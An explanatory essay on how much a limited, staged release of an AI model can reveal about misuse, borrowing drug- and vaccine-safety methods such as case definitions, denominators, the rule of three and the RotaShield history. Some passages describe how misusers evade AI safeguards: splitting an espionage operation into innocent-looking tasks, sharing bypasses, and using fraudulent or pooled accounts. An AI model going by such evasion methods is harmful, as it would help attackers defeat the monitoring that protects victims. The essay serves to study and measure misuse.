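# What a Limited Release of an AI Model Can and Cannot Reveal About Misuse

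## Staged releases and the drug-safety problem they resemble

A staged release gives people access to an AI model in steps before the developer opens it to everyone. The steps may differ in the number of users, the type of user or the features available. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, describes the time between steps as a chance to reduce risk, for instance by watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists staged release among the ways a developer can lower the risk from a new model.

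Much of that risk is misuse, which means a person deliberately using the model to cause harm, as distinct from accidents and from the model acting on its own. If a first stage passes without any known misuse, the developer has an apparent reason to give more people access. The strength of that reason depends on how much misuse the stage could have revealed. Drug regulators face a similar problem. They approve a medicine after a few thousand people have taken it, but some harms are so rare that they appear only after millions have.

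### Forms of staged release

A developer can release a weaker version of a model first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it published in four sizes over nine months.

Another approach is to release the full-strength model to only a few users. On 26 June, OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. It announced the public launch in July, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026), so the limited stage lasted only weeks.

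Vetting adds a check on who uses the model. According to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google at first gave Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep it from hackers. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which offers early access to organisations such as governments, hospitals and telecoms companies, requires applicants to undergo background checks and track which employees use the model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gave selected organisations an early model for finding software flaws.

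Finally, a developer can release a model broadly but hold back particular features. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but give only a limited group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

### The GPT-2 release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million version in May and the 774-million version in August. In August it also wrote that malicious use of the 774-million version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change its decision about the largest one. It released that version, with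 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

Anyone could download the published versions and run them privately, so OpenAI had no usage logs to read. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they instead watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and talked to security experts. They sorted possible misusers into three tiers: people with little skill who were curious or ideologically motivated, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers. They found people discussing misuse, which they attributed to press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. They found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse.

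At the last step OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. Solaiman and colleagues explained that the most capable groups are the hardest to observe, so the quiet forums mainly supported a narrow conclusion, that the less skilled tiers were a less immediate threat than they had thought.

The evidence had two further weaknesses. Because anyone could download the models, OpenAI had no reliable count of users, and without one nobody can say what rate of misuse would be consistent with receiving no reports of it. The early stages also tested smaller models, but OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as outputs grew more reliable and coherent.

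Some of the most useful evidence came from experiments. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, which showed that this misuse was feasible even if no one on a forum was attempting it. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full version.

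### Buying time and gathering evidence

Developers stage releases for two purposes, which they often conflate. One is to gain time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes GPT-2's staged release as providing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls that release the canonical example of time as a policy instrument.

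The case for giving defenders more time is clearest in cybersecurity. A defender who finds a flaw must write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, whereas an attacker needs only a working exploit. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this imbalance as a mathematical game. An AI lab first commits to a release schedule. A defender and an attacker then race over a set of software flaws, taking one action per round. Each side's AI model determines the chance that its action succeeds. An exploit's damage is proportional to the share of machines still unpatched. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also study it to find the flaw it fixes.

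When both sides get the new model at once, the attacker still has less to do than the defender. Giving the defender a head start was the lab's best choice across the range of capabilities that Landolt and colleagues tried. They took those capabilities from a panel of language models acting as forecasters, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The head start also helps less if attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere or if defenders are slow to deploy their fixes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* adds both factors to the calculation. Google DeepMind promises its Fairwind partners a "critical head start", and OpenAI launched a pilot to give defenders its most capable models first.

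The other purpose is to gather evidence. OpenAI wrote that its GPT-5.6 preview would test whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work.

A release stage can give defenders time to prepare without providing any evidence about misuse. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the lab commits to its schedule at the start, and the defender benefits whether or not the lab learns anything along the way. A stage limited to hospital security teams might protect hospitals very well but reveal almost nothing about what a fraudster would do with the model. Stricter vetting reveals even less, because it leaves fewer misusers to observe. The extra time may well justify such a stage. It is still an open question what a lab can infer about misuse after wider release from seeing little or none during a stage, and drug-safety methods can help answer it.

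### How drug safety handles rare harms

A new medicine goes through laboratory and animal tests and then, usually, three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests it on 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients, looking for side effects and early signs that it works. Phase 3 typically involves 300 to 3,000 patients and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug. *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of what AI oversight could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), stresses that the developer bears the burden of proof at each stage.

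Trials of this size are too small to reliably detect rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 people who take it. Among 3,000 trial patients, the expected number of cases is 0.3, and the chance of no cases is about 74%. Even if one case occurred, it might look like bad luck. If ten million people later take the drug, about 1,000 will develop liver failure.

Besides being small, many trials are too short to catch slow harms, and they tend to leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses. Doctors later prescribe the drug to these patients anyway, sometimes for conditions nobody tested it on. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) says side effects in such groups are nearly impossible to anticipate before a product is in use.

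Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. Much of what they learn comes from spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and others voluntarily submit when they suspect that a drug has caused harm. The FDA collects these reports in a database called FAERS, and the European Union uses one called EudraVigilance. Many cases are never reported, and a report alone cannot prove that the drug caused the harm. But the reports can produce a signal, a pattern that suggests a new harm and justifies an investigation. Regulators also use active surveillance, in which investigators follow a set procedure to search the records of a defined group of patients, without waiting for reports.

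Weidinger and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Reports to the US vaccine database helped uncover it, and health authorities responded with a warning and adjusted dosage advice for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17.

### Where the comparison holds

The first stage of a model release reaches few users, the worst misuse is rare, and the developer learns of only part of it. A drug trial followed by spontaneous reporting involves the same conditions, and the same arithmetic applies to counting liver failures and phishing campaigns.

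*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, argues that the surveillance of drugs after approval is the right model for monitoring what deployed AI can do. Such surveillance covers the product as people actually use it, and it can pick out a few severe events among many minor ones. The paper adds that reports can go to a regulator instead of the company. This also matters in a staged release, because the developer is counting evidence against its own launch.

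### Where it fails

Unlike patients who suffer side effects, people who misuse a model choose what they do, and the release itself affects their choices. Someone who fails the vetting, or who suspects that the developer is watching closely in the first weeks, can wait. Others will disguise their requests. Side effects in different patients are also mostly independent of one another, whereas one person who finds a bypass, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, can post it for thousands to copy. Misuse can therefore arrive in bursts, and a rate measured before a burst is a poor guide to the rate after it.

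Stability AI began offering hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022 and planned to publish the model's weights (its learned parameters) later, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, add that the beta testing reportedly included no attempt to make the model produce non-consensual sexual images of real people. The official open release came in August. DreamBooth, a tool that could teach such a model a particular person's face from three to five photographs, appeared in September. Within months, communities had formed around making non-consensual images. Adding more beta testers would not have revealed a harm that depended on a tool released after the beta, although testing aimed at this kind of abuse might have given some warning.

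A drug also keeps the same composition from trial to pharmacy, while an AI system changes with updates and context. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) gives this as its main reservation about the comparison. During its GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI planned to fix newly discovered bypasses and to loosen safeguards that blocked legitimate work. Such changes may improve the product, but observations from week one then no longer describe the safeguards in place by week four.

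Sometimes the two groups of users get different products. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that vetted defenders received the model without its cyber guardrails. Everyone else was to get it later, presumably with the guardrails. If the defenders didn't misuse the model, that would be no evidence that the guardrails work.

The developer of a hosted AI model can observe how people use it much more closely than a drug company can through databases of spontaneous reports. The developer knows how many accounts are active and can often read what users asked for. OpenAI runs safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that flag or block harmful material, on GPT-5.6's output as the model generates it. A flag can lead to a review of the same account's other conversations.

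The logs record what a user asked, but seldom what the user did with the answer. They also make intent hard to judge. OpenAI gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from the code's owner or from someone who stole it. A doctor recording liver failure has a diagnosis to work with, but Weidinger and colleagues note that the open-ended uses of generative AI make it hard to define what to measure. Once users can download the weights, as with GPT-2, the developer has no logs.

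### Four factors behind a quiet first stage

Call one event that meets a written definition of misuse a case. The number of cases a developer should expect to see depends on the true rate among the general public and on four factors:

- the number exposed, meaning how many accounts (or conversations, or days of use) could have produced a case;
- the selection factor, which is the misuse rate among admitted users divided by the rate expected among the general public;
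- the share of the resulting harm that has surfaced by the day of the decision;
- the detection sensitivity, which is the share of true cases that someone eventually notices, records and links to the model.

To a first approximation these multiply:

expected cases seen = number exposed × public rate × selection factor × share surfaced × detection sensitivity

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer admits 10,000 accounts to the first stage, and that one account in 2,000 among the general public would produce a case of harmful misuse over a period of that length. An ordinary cross-section of the public would produce five cases, but vetting cuts the rate to a fifth, which leaves one. If half of cases surface before the developer decides whether to widen access, and the developer detects 40% of those, the expected number of visible cases is 0.2. If cases arise independently, the chance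 of seeing none is about 82%. After a general release, ten million ordinary accounts would produce about 5,000 cases over a period of the same length.

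## Deciding what counts as a case and what to divide by

The calculation above depends on what the developer counts as a case of harmful misuse. The developer could count every user who asks for a phishing email, even if the model refuses, or only users whose emails are used to empty someone's bank account. Requests are far more common than emptied accounts, so the same release can have many cases under the first definition and none under the second.

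In 2003 Colorado reported 2,947 cases of illness from West Nile virus and Nebraska 1,942, while Kansas, which borders both, reported 91. A chapter in *Advances in Patient Safety* (2005) attributes the gap mainly to how the states defined a case. Colorado and Nebraska counted patients with a feverish illness, and Kansas did not.

A developer that defines a case after the limited release already knows which events each wording would exclude. Suppose a reviewer finds that a user got working malware from the model, but finds no victim. If the full launch is a week away, the developer will be tempted to decide that a case requires a victim. Writing the definition before the limited release removes that option.

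The definition of a case also has to stay the same for periods to be comparable. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025 and mentions only breaches of the company's Usage Policy as grounds for a ban. The January 2026 edition reports 1.45 million for the next six months, and the July 2026 edition reports 11.4 million for the six months after that. Both add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions as grounds. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from more misuse, more users, better detection or wider grounds. A ban is also not always a confirmed case, since Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026.

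### From attempt to harm

A misuser attempts to get harmful help, and the safeguards may block the attempt. If they don't, the model may produce a harmful output. The person may then use that output in the world, and that use may cause harm. A developer can count events at any of these points.

| Event counted | What the count can indicate | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Interest in misuse among admitted users | Whether the model helped anyone, and how many attempts looked innocent |
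| Blocked attempt | How often the safeguards act | How many attempts got through |
| Harmful output | How often the safeguards fail | Whether the output worked and whether anyone used it |
| Use in the world | Whether people act on what they get | Uses outside the developer's view, and whether they succeeded |
| Completed harm | The damage that the release should avoid | Near misses, and whether the harm would have happened without the model |

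Blocked attempts are the easiest to count because safety classifiers log them automatically, but many flags are false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real case. An increase in blocked attempts could also come from either more attackers or a stricter classifier.

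The number of cases depends on which event is counted, as one real operation shows. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. This was one case if we count operations, about 30 if we count targets, and a handful if we count successful intrusions. A count of individual requests could have missed the operation, because the attackers had split the work into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Some of what Claude produced was also useless to them, including stolen credentials that didn't work.

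Counting only attempts can also hide growing danger. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If AI doubles only the chance of success, the expected damage doubles but the number of attempts stays the same. Across their nine attack scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the risk that AI added.

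For a hosted model, the most practical event to count is usually a harmful output that the user evidently meant to misuse, because the developer can see it in the logs and it shows that the safeguards failed. Completed harms deserve a separate count, since they matter most and the developer will see few of them.

### Levels of certainty in vaccine safety

Vaccine researchers had a similar problem with definitions. When working groups reviewed 120 vaccine safety studies, they found nine different temperature cut-offs for fever. The Brighton Collaboration, an international network of experts formed in 2001, writes standard case definitions so that researchers can compare results from different studies and countries.

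Each definition sets out levels of certainty based on the available evidence. *Disentangling a Thorny Issue* explains that level 1 for myocarditis requires either inflammation in a sample of heart tissue or both a raised blood marker of heart damage and an abnormal scan. Level 2 accepts symptoms with other supporting test results, and level 3 accepts weaker evidence. Level 4 is for reports with too little information to judge, and level 5 is for events that are not cases. Because unclear reports have their own category, reviewers don't have to discard them or guess how to classify them.

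Researchers can then repeat an analysis with a strict definition and a broad one to see if the answer changes. Gedeborg, Holm and colleagues (2023) did this with 342 hospital records in *Validation of myocarditis diagnoses in the Swedish patient register*. They placed 327 of the records in levels 1 to 3, and the estimated vaccine risk barely changed when they counted only levels 1 and 2. A second reviewer rechecked some of the records without seeing the first verdict. All 30 records sampled from levels 1 and 2 stayed within those levels, but 12 of the 21 records in levels 3 to 5 changed level, and 8 of those 12 switched between case and non-case.

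A developer could write the same kind of definition for misuse. For malware meant for use against someone without their permission, it might read:

- **Level 1:** the logs show that the model produced the malware, and a victim or outside investigator confirms an attack with it.
- **Level 2:** the malware works when the developer tests it, and the user stated or clearly showed an intention to attack someone.
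- **Level 3:** the code appears harmful and there are signs of intent, but one or the other remains in doubt.
- **Insufficient information:** a classifier flagged the conversation, but reviewers cannot judge it.

The Swedish results suggest that two people should review every borderline record. Experts also disagree when they judge AI conversations. When OpenAI had clinicians rate its model's responses to people in mental distress, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

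The developer should grade the model's contribution separately from whether the misuse took place. The Brighton Collaboration's founders avoided the labels "definite", "probable" and "possible" because readers could take them to describe either the illness or the vaccine's role in causing it. Similarly, an investigator may be sure that a fraud took place but unsure whether a model helped.

The Brighton Collaboration's *Case Definition Companion Guides* provide standard forms for recording the evidence each level of certainty requires. A developer needs similar forms before launch, because it cannot later classify a conversation it did not keep.

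### What to divide by

The rate of misuse depends on how the developer measures exposure as well as on how it defines a case.

Suppose a 30-day stage has 5,000 accounts, each active on 20 days, with four conversations per active day. Fifty of the users are motivated misusers, meaning people who seriously try to misuse the model. Ten of them succeed, once each.

| Denominator | Amount | Rate from the same ten cases |
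|---|---:|---:|
| Accounts | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Active account-days | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Conversations | 400,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Motivated misusers | 50 | 1 in 5 |

All four rates are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per account is the easiest to scale up to a planned number of users, but it counts someone who joined yesterday the same as someone who has had access for a month. Dividing by account-days corrects for this, which matters when a developer admits people gradually.

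The rate per conversation is useful for estimating how many conversations staff will need to review, but it is a poor measure of danger. If ordinary users start chatting twice as much, the rate falls by almost half even though the number of misusers and victims stays the same. The rate per motivated misuser is the best measure of how well the safeguards resist people who are trying to get past them, but a developer seldom knows how many such people it has admitted.

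OpenAI's figures on mental health show the same effect in real data. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. Someone who saw only the message figure could easily underestimate how many people were affected.

### When accounts are not people

Dividing by accounts works best when each account belongs to one person, but misusers have good reasons to set theirs up differently. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

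If one person misuses the model once from each of ten accounts, the developer counts ten cases. These cases are not independent, so statistical methods that assume independence will make the estimated rate look more certain than it is.

Resellers instead cause developers to undercount. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) links the unofficial market in model access to regional restrictions and high prices. One such service, Poison Claude, says it routes customers' requests through a pool of accounts, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that a configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users. A developer that bans one account in such a pool may record one case when several customers were misusing the model through it. The developer also undercounts the people who had access to the model.

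The developer should therefore group accounts that probably belong together and count the people or organisations behind them as well as the accounts. Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, internet addresses and coordinated timing. Identity checks make this easier when the release is limited to a small group of vetted users, but an approved organisation may still let hundreds of employees use one account.

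### A large case series without a denominator

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), by Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose these 832 from a larger group that Anthropic investigated and banned in that period, because their records were detailed enough to match each user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

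Each user received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Because the score adds these parts instead of multiplying them, someone who built working malware would still get a substantial score even if nobody had found a victim. The score measures how concerning the misuse was and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

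The share of users at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic did improve its cyber classifiers after discovering the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, around the start of the second period.

Better detection could even explain the whole rise. Suppose that each period had 1,000 low-risk misusers and 500 at medium risk or higher. If the company caught 20% of both groups in the first period, it would have 200 low-risk accounts and 100 riskier ones, so 33% would be medium risk or higher. If it then caught 20% of the low-risk group again but 50% of the riskier group, it would have 200 and 250, and the share would rise to 56% without any change in the misusers.

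Guru and colleagues also saw a shift towards techniques that attackers use once they are inside a network, and they take this shift as evidence of a real change. They may be right, but a company that had become better at catching advanced attackers would see the same shift.

A case series like this is good evidence of what kinds of misuse exist. Of the 832 users, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Such details help a developer write case definitions and decide what its classifiers should look for. But without the total number of users and a rough estimate of how many misusers went unnoticed, the series cannot show how common misuse is or whether it is becoming more common.

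### The DALL·E 2 preview

OpenAI published a rate of policy violations during an earlier staged release. In April 2022 it began previewing DALL·E 2, an image generator, with a limited number of trusted users. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that they had created more than 3 million images by 18 May. OpenAI's systems had flagged less than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. The confirmed rate was therefore below roughly 0.015%, or one in 6,700 downloaded or shared images.

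Because this figure has a denominator, a planner can scale it up. If the rate stayed the same, 10 million downloaded or shared images would contain up to 1,500 confirmed violations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway* gave the 0.05% as a share of all generated images, but OpenAI had counted only images that people downloaded or shared. It did not say how many there were. The rate is per image, so it could reflect many users with one violation each or a few with dozens. It covers only violations that the system flagged, among trusted users whom OpenAI had asked not to share photorealistic faces. OpenAI also changed its filters and monitoring during the preview, so a later rate from the same users might not be comparable.

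### Choosing the rate that would change the decision

Before the limited release begins, the developer should decide what rate of misuse would make it delay or change the wider release. One way is to choose the largest number of cases it would accept in a year and divide it by the planned number of accounts. The acceptable number should depend on how severe the harm is. The acceptable numbers in this table are invented.

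| Type of harm | Acceptable cases per year | Threshold with 1 million accounts | Threshold with 10 million accounts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam campaign | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fraud with serious losses | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attack with mass casualties | 0.01 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of 0.01 means accepting about a 1% chance of one such attack in a year. No limited release could measure a rate of one in a billion, so a decision about such harms has to rely on other evidence, such as direct tests of the safeguards.

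Murray and colleagues argue that thresholds based on expected harm are easier to agree on than those based on a model's abilities. They also advise against basing decisions on their exact estimates yet. The experts they consulted disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. A developer should therefore try a range of values and see whether its decision changes.

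The threshold also has to match the event the developer counts. Suppose one harmful output in 20 leads to a serious fraud. A limit of 100 frauds a year then corresponds to 2,000 harmful outputs, or one for every 5,000 accounts in a release to 10 million. That rate is easier to measure than one fraud per 100,000 accounts, but the threshold is only as accurate as the estimate of one in 20.

The rate must also cover the same length of time as the release stage. One harmful output per 5,000 accounts in a year is about one per 60,000 in a month, if misuse is spread evenly over the year. If vetting cuts the misuse rate to a fifth of the public's, a one-month stage would have to distinguish rates above and below one in 300,000 accounts.

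## Calculating how rare a harm the release could detect

A stage with 300,000 accounts is too small to show whether the rate of misuse is above or below one case per 300,000 accounts. If the true rate were one in 300,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no cases. The developer can use a simple formula to calculate how many accounts it would need and, if a stage produces no cases, how high the rate of misuse could still be.

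### The rule of three

Suppose each account has the same probability *p* of producing a case, independently of the others. One account stays free of cases with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* accounts all stay free of cases with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The higher the rate, the less likely a quiet stage becomes. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set the probability of a quiet stage to 5%:

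(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*N*

By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 accounts produces a case, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 in 1,000. The approximation is good for samples larger than about 30. *The First Positive* (2000), a paper on interpreting medical tests, gives the exact numerator for 13,000 exposures as 2.9954 rather than 3.

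The statistician Thomas Louis published a note on such limits in 1981, but the rule became widely known through a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on a scan, and it caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. When they gave a new agent to 167 patients, none had a reaction. The rule's upper limit is 3/167, or 1.8%, so the new agent could still have been 12 times as dangerous as the old one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when colleagues reported keyhole operations without any deaths or complications.

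The upper limit is the rate at which only 5% of stages this size would end without a case. It is easily mistaken for the most likely rate. A developer who wants a stricter standard than 5% can use 1%, which raises the limit from about 3/*N* to about 4.6/*N*. If the stage produces one case, the 95% upper limit rises to about 4.7/*N*.

### A quiet stage with 20,000 accounts

Suppose a developer gives 20,000 accounts access to a new model for 90 days and confirms no case of misuse. The upper limit on the rate of misuse is 3/20,000, or about one case in 6,700 accounts. If 100 million people then used the model for 90 days and misused it at that rate, there would be 15,000 cases.

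Counting account-days gives the same answer. The stage had 1.8 million account-days, so the upper limit is one case per 600,000 account-days. Over the same period, 100 million users would have nine billion account-days, so the limit would allow 15,000 cases. If the developer admitted people gradually and the average account had access for only 45 of the 90 days, the stage had half as many account-days, and the limit would allow 30,000 cases.

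These figures do not yet allow for vetting, late harms or missed cases, so the real upper limit is probably higher.

### How many accounts a stage needs

Before the release, the developer can turn the calculation around and ask how likely the stage is to produce at least one case if the true rate is *p*. This probability is the stage's detection power:

detection power = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With 20,000 accounts, the power is 98% if the true rate is one in 5,000, 63% if it is one in 20,000 and 18% if it is one in 100,000. At one in a million it is 2%, so the developer would almost certainly see nothing whether or not the harm was real.

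A single case may be a reviewer's mistake or the work of one unusual person, so the developer may want a stage large enough to produce at least three cases.

| True rate | Accounts for a 95% chance of at least one case | Accounts for a 95% chance of at least three cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6.3 million |

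Being 95% certain of seeing at least three cases takes only about twice as many accounts as being 95% certain of seeing at least one, because a stage large enough for that will already produce three cases on average.

At the threshold of one in 300,000, the developer would need about 900,000 accounts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A preview for 300 trusted partners would have that chance only if at least one partner in 100 misused the model.

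Some medical harms are too rare for any trial to detect. The oral polio vaccine caused paralysis about once in every 750,000 to 1.2 million doses, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a 2004 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A trial would need between 2.3 million and 3.6 million doses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case.

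### Harms that also happen without the model

The table works for events that cannot occur without the model, such as the model writing working malware for someone who wants to attack a company. If nobody has access, the count is zero, so a single case is informative. But people commit fraud with or without AI, so a few frauds among the admitted users may be no more than would have happened anyway.

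To find out whether a model adds to such a harm, the developer has to compare two groups. Suppose that one account in 10,000 on the developer's current model leads to a confirmed fraud in 90 days, and the developer wants to know if a new model would double that rate. It randomly gives some accounts the new model and leaves the others on the old one. For rare events, the number of accounts needed in each group is approximately

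*n* = (1.96 + 1.64)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate with the old model and *p*₂ the rate with the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 1.64 gives a 95% chance of detecting a real doubling. The squared sum is about 13, so

*n* = 13 × 0.0003 / 0.0001² = 390,000

The developer needs 390,000 accounts in each group, or 780,000 altogether. If there were no background cases and the new model caused extra cases at the same rate, 30,000 accounts would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Many researchers accept an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which would still take about 235,000 accounts per group.

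The comparison needs so many accounts because random variation can hide the difference. With 30,000 accounts per group, the developer should expect three frauds with the old model and six with the new one, but counts that small often differ by three by chance alone. With 390,000 per group, it should expect 39 and 78, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

A higher background rate increases the number of accounts needed. If the old model's rate were one in 1,000 and the new model still added one case per 10,000 accounts, detecting the increase would take about 2.7 million accounts in each group. Completed harms often have a background rate, so this is another reason to also count harmful outputs in the logs, which have none.

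### The RotaShield vaccine

The history of RotaShield shows how easily a small trial can miss a harm that already occurs at some background rate. RotaShield, made by Wyeth, was the first rotavirus vaccine licensed in the United States. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children, and in the 1990s it hospitalised about 50,000 American children a year.

The harm was intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. An enema of air or fluid can often unfold the bowel, but some infants need surgery. Without any vaccine, between one in 3,000 and one in 2,000 infants developed the condition before their first birthday.

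CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) reports that five of 10,054 infants vaccinated before the vaccine was licensed developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 infants in the control groups. The rate was more than twice as high among the vaccinated infants, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still occur in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time by chance.

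Even these figures overstate the evidence. The 10,054 infants came from 27 trials of several candidate vaccines, and only about 7,000 infants received RotaShield before licensing, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. Later studies estimated the added risk at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the expected number of extra cases among 7,000 infants was 0.7, and the chance of seeing none was about 50%.

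Because of the five cases, regulators listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible side effect. Government advisers also asked for monitoring after licensing. Regulators licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998, and by June 1999 doctors had given an estimated 1.5 million doses.

The first report of intussusception reached VAERS, the national database of spontaneous reports on vaccines, in December. In the previous eight years, the database had received only four such reports for all other vaccines. The investigation described in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) began on 27 May 1999, after nine reports. By 7 July there were 15.

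The 15 reports did not clearly exceed the number expected by chance. CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would develop intussusception by chance in the week after one of the 1.5 million doses, and VAERS had received only 11 reports of such cases. But CDC knew that many cases are never reported, and the timing was suspicious because 13 of the 15 infants had fallen ill after their first dose, and 12 within a week of a dose.

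CDC also had early results from two other sources. At Northern California Kaiser Permanente, a health provider that had vaccinated 9,802 infants, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate among unvaccinated infants. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50, so the result was compatible with no added risk or with a very large one. The rate among recently vaccinated infants in Minnesota was similar. Neither study had enough power to be conclusive, but all three sources suggested that the vaccine increased the risk. On 16 July, CDC recommended that doctors stop giving the vaccine until more data were available.

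The larger studies confirmed the suspicion. Murphy and colleagues compared 429 infants with intussusception to 1,763 similar infants without it. Vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to develop it three to seven days after the first dose. A separate study of 463,277 children, of whom 56,253 had received the vaccine, found that vaccinated children were 30 times as likely to develop it in the same period. In October 1999 Wyeth withdrew RotaShield, and the government's vaccine advisers stopped recommending it.

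Even then, the size of the risk remained uncertain. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) reports a range from one extra case in 5,000 vaccinated infants to one in 12,000. A relative risk of 30 can correspond to an absolute risk of only one in 10,000 because intussusception is so rare in any given week.

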